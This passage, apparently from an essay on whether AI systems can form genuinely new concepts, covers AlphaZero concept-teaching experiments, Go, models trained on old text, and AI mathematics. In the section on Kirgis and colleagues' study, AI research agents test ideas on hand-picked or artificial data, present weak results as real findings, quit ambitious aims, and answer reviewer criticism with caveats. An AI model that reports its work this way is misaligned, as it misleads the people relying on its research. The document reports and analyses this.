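at every point. Such a v picks out something that AlphaZero tends to increase by its choice. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)

To find which candidates could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept and checked whether it then made better moves in new positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, because patterns from human games could describe them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games could. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

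Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
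| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before study and 24 of 52 afterwards, and the fourth player improved by one puzzle. Schut and colleagues describe no control group, so some of the improvement may come from easier puzzles or from learning what AlphaZero's moves generally look like. The players' comments are better evidence that they understood particular plans. For example, one player recognised that an odd-looking bishop move provoked a pawn advance that would matter later.

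AlphaZero mostly used familiar ideas in a new way. Human players already provoked weaknesses and sacrificed queens, but AlphaZero gave less weight to material and more to space and active pieces, and it switched readily between the two sides of the board. Schut and colleagues suggest that it lacked the rules of thumb that direct human attention elsewhere.

The experiment counts against a broad version of the abstraction barrier, since AlphaZero, without human games or experience, formed useful concepts that strong players lacked. It does not rule out a narrower version, because people had already turned chess into symbols by defining the board, the pieces and the rules, so AlphaZero did not have to discover these from raw observation.

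The equipment objection also gets some support, because people could learn what the machine had found. However, the researchers had chosen these concepts because they were easy to teach. Many of the candidates they discarded probably applied to only one position or were already familiar, but any concept too complex for a person would probably have been discarded with them.

In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades, then improved noticeably after AlphaGo's victories, as players began to try more new moves. Players may have improved partly by memorising openings, but human knowledge of the game had clearly not reached its limit.

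### Language models that read only old text

Several groups have partly turned the example of a model without Newton's physics into a real experiment by training language models only on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to ignore later discoveries does not reliably remove its knowledge of them.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest of these models, talkie, which has 13 billion weights. It was trained on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931, less than 2% of the 15 trillion tokens that a modern model of similar size can train on. Far less text survives from before Newton, so nobody can run the original thought experiment at full scale.

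Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. The team behind talkie avoided modern AI tools for reading scanned pages, because these can insert present-day facts into old documents. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by measuring how much descriptions of 2,344 dated events surprise a model. If the model assigns a description of B bytes the probability p, its surprise is

−(log₂ p)/B

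bits per byte. A 100-byte description with a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰ scores 1.5. For models trained on old text, the surprise begins to rise around the cutoff date and stays higher for later events, as it should. The check is imperfect, since a model may know about an earlier event from a modern book that slipped into the collection.

Hla's GPT-1900 comes closest to a test of scientific discovery. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a version with 3.29 billion weights and extra training on old physics texts. This version uses a specially trained base model because the standard one had seen some text from after 1900. A second card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes a version trained by reinforcement learning to reason about why nineteenth-century physics cannot explain the photoelectric effect, the radiation of hot bodies or radioactive decay. The card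 reports a score of 0.58 on a physics test.

Such training supplies much of the discovery. Someone who knows modern physics has chosen the observations that matter and told the model that they contradict the old theory. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained observations and did not know which ones would lead to quantum theory. Pavel Panchekha, a computer scientist, similarly argues that scientists of the time could not have written a comprehensible prompt that led to the discovery of calculus, evolution or special relativity.

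*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports failures like those the abstraction barrier predicts. A model trained on classical Chinese explains the internet in terms of Qing dynasty manufacturing quotas and Bitcoin in terms of ritual jade. But a Qing official who met only the words "internet" and "Bitcoin" would have had no better way to guess their meaning.

These models are small and have no laboratory, so a failure by any of them is weak evidence for the barrier, but a success would be strong evidence against it. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested asking a model whose knowledge ends in 1911 to come up with general relativity. For a fair test, the experimenters would have to answer the model's requests for measurements without hinting at which ones to request.

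### New ideas in AI mathematics

Mathematics has the advantage that people can agree on whether a proof is correct. It is still a matter of judgement whether the proof contains a new idea, and mathematicians have reached different verdicts on different AI systems.

Timothy Gowers, who helped to grade AlphaProof's Olympiad solutions in 2024, was impressed that it had found a non-obvious construction. FunSearch, a predecessor of AlphaEvolve, wrote programs in 2023 that built large sets of points with no three in a line. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the project, said he learned something from studying them. One program for a related problem revealed an unexpected symmetry, which the researchers used to get a better result. In late 2025 Terence Tao proposed the phrase "artificial general cleverness" for the ability to solve hard problems by somewhat improvised means, and distinguished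 it from intelligence.

These judgements predate the much more impressive results of 2026. Experts who objected to uncredited ideas in two of OpenAI's August results were criticizing the lack of credit as much as the lack of depth. Human mathematicians also work mostly by applying known ideas in new places, which can produce work as important as general relativity.

A better sign of a new concept is that other people go on to use it. Mathematicians adopted Évariste Galois's idea of a group because it helped with problems he had never considered. If unrelated papers started to rely on a definition that an AI system had introduced, that would be strong evidence against the abstraction barrier, whatever anyone thought of the original proof. Lean could make such use easy to count, because it records which definitions each formal proof depends on, but the evidence would take years to accumulate.

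Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is compatible with all three positions. Someone who believes that quantity becomes quality can point out that people had failed to prove it for 167 years. A defender of the equipment objection can point to Masullo's rival draft, which, if it holds, shows that a person could solve the problem without AI. The abstraction barrier is also unaffected if the proof's 17 million lines use only existing concepts, which is hard to check without an ordinary paper.

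### Two research questions without a checker

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI agent on research that no program can check. They gave the agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, the central research questions from two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, web access, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

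The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

Both papers scored at least as high on originality as on any other criterion, and the agents proposed directions close to those the human researchers had taken, so a lack of ideas was not the main problem. The agents tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets, then presented the negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterward.

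More resources would probably not have helped, because both agents spent less than half of their model budget and stopped with hours to spare. They also had AI reviewers read their drafts dozens of times. The reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment. Checking by copies works well when the remedy is obvious, as in the port of Bun, but here somebody had to decide that the whole approach was wrong.

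Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems but argue that the papers were too poor for bias to explain the result. When they repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, nearly all the same failures occurred. Both models are now well behind the best available, so the result may be out of date.

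The experiment also lacks a human comparison. The original researchers had spent months on their questions, and NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submitted papers. Another expert with six days and the same budget might have failed too, but would probably have used more of the time and been less likely to disregard the page limit, which the agents ignored.

### Which findings separate the positions

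The table shows how the main findings bear on each position.

| Finding | Quantity becomes quality | Only better equipment | Abstraction barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero formed useful concepts without human games | Supports it | Fits, since people learned some of them | Counts against the broad version |
| AI systems proved famous open conjectures | Fits | Fits | Fits, if the proofs use existing concepts |
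| Agents left time and money unused and wrote weak papers | Counts against a simple version | Fits | Fits, but poor judgement explains it better |
| Small models of old text misunderstand modern things | Fits | Fits | Fits |

No finding yet shows which is right, the view that quantity becomes quality or the equipment objection. On both views, AI systems will solve problems faster than people and will solve some that people have not. The views differ only on whether people with the same tools could eventually understand every solution, and Schut and colleagues removed the cases that would have tested this.

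Researchers could still test this with chess by selecting concepts that measurably improve AlphaZero's play but are hard to teach to another network, then giving grandmasters a chess engine and several months to master them. If the grandmasters succeeded, that would be good evidence for the equipment objection. If they kept failing, there would be good reason to think that some useful ideas are too large for people to grasp.
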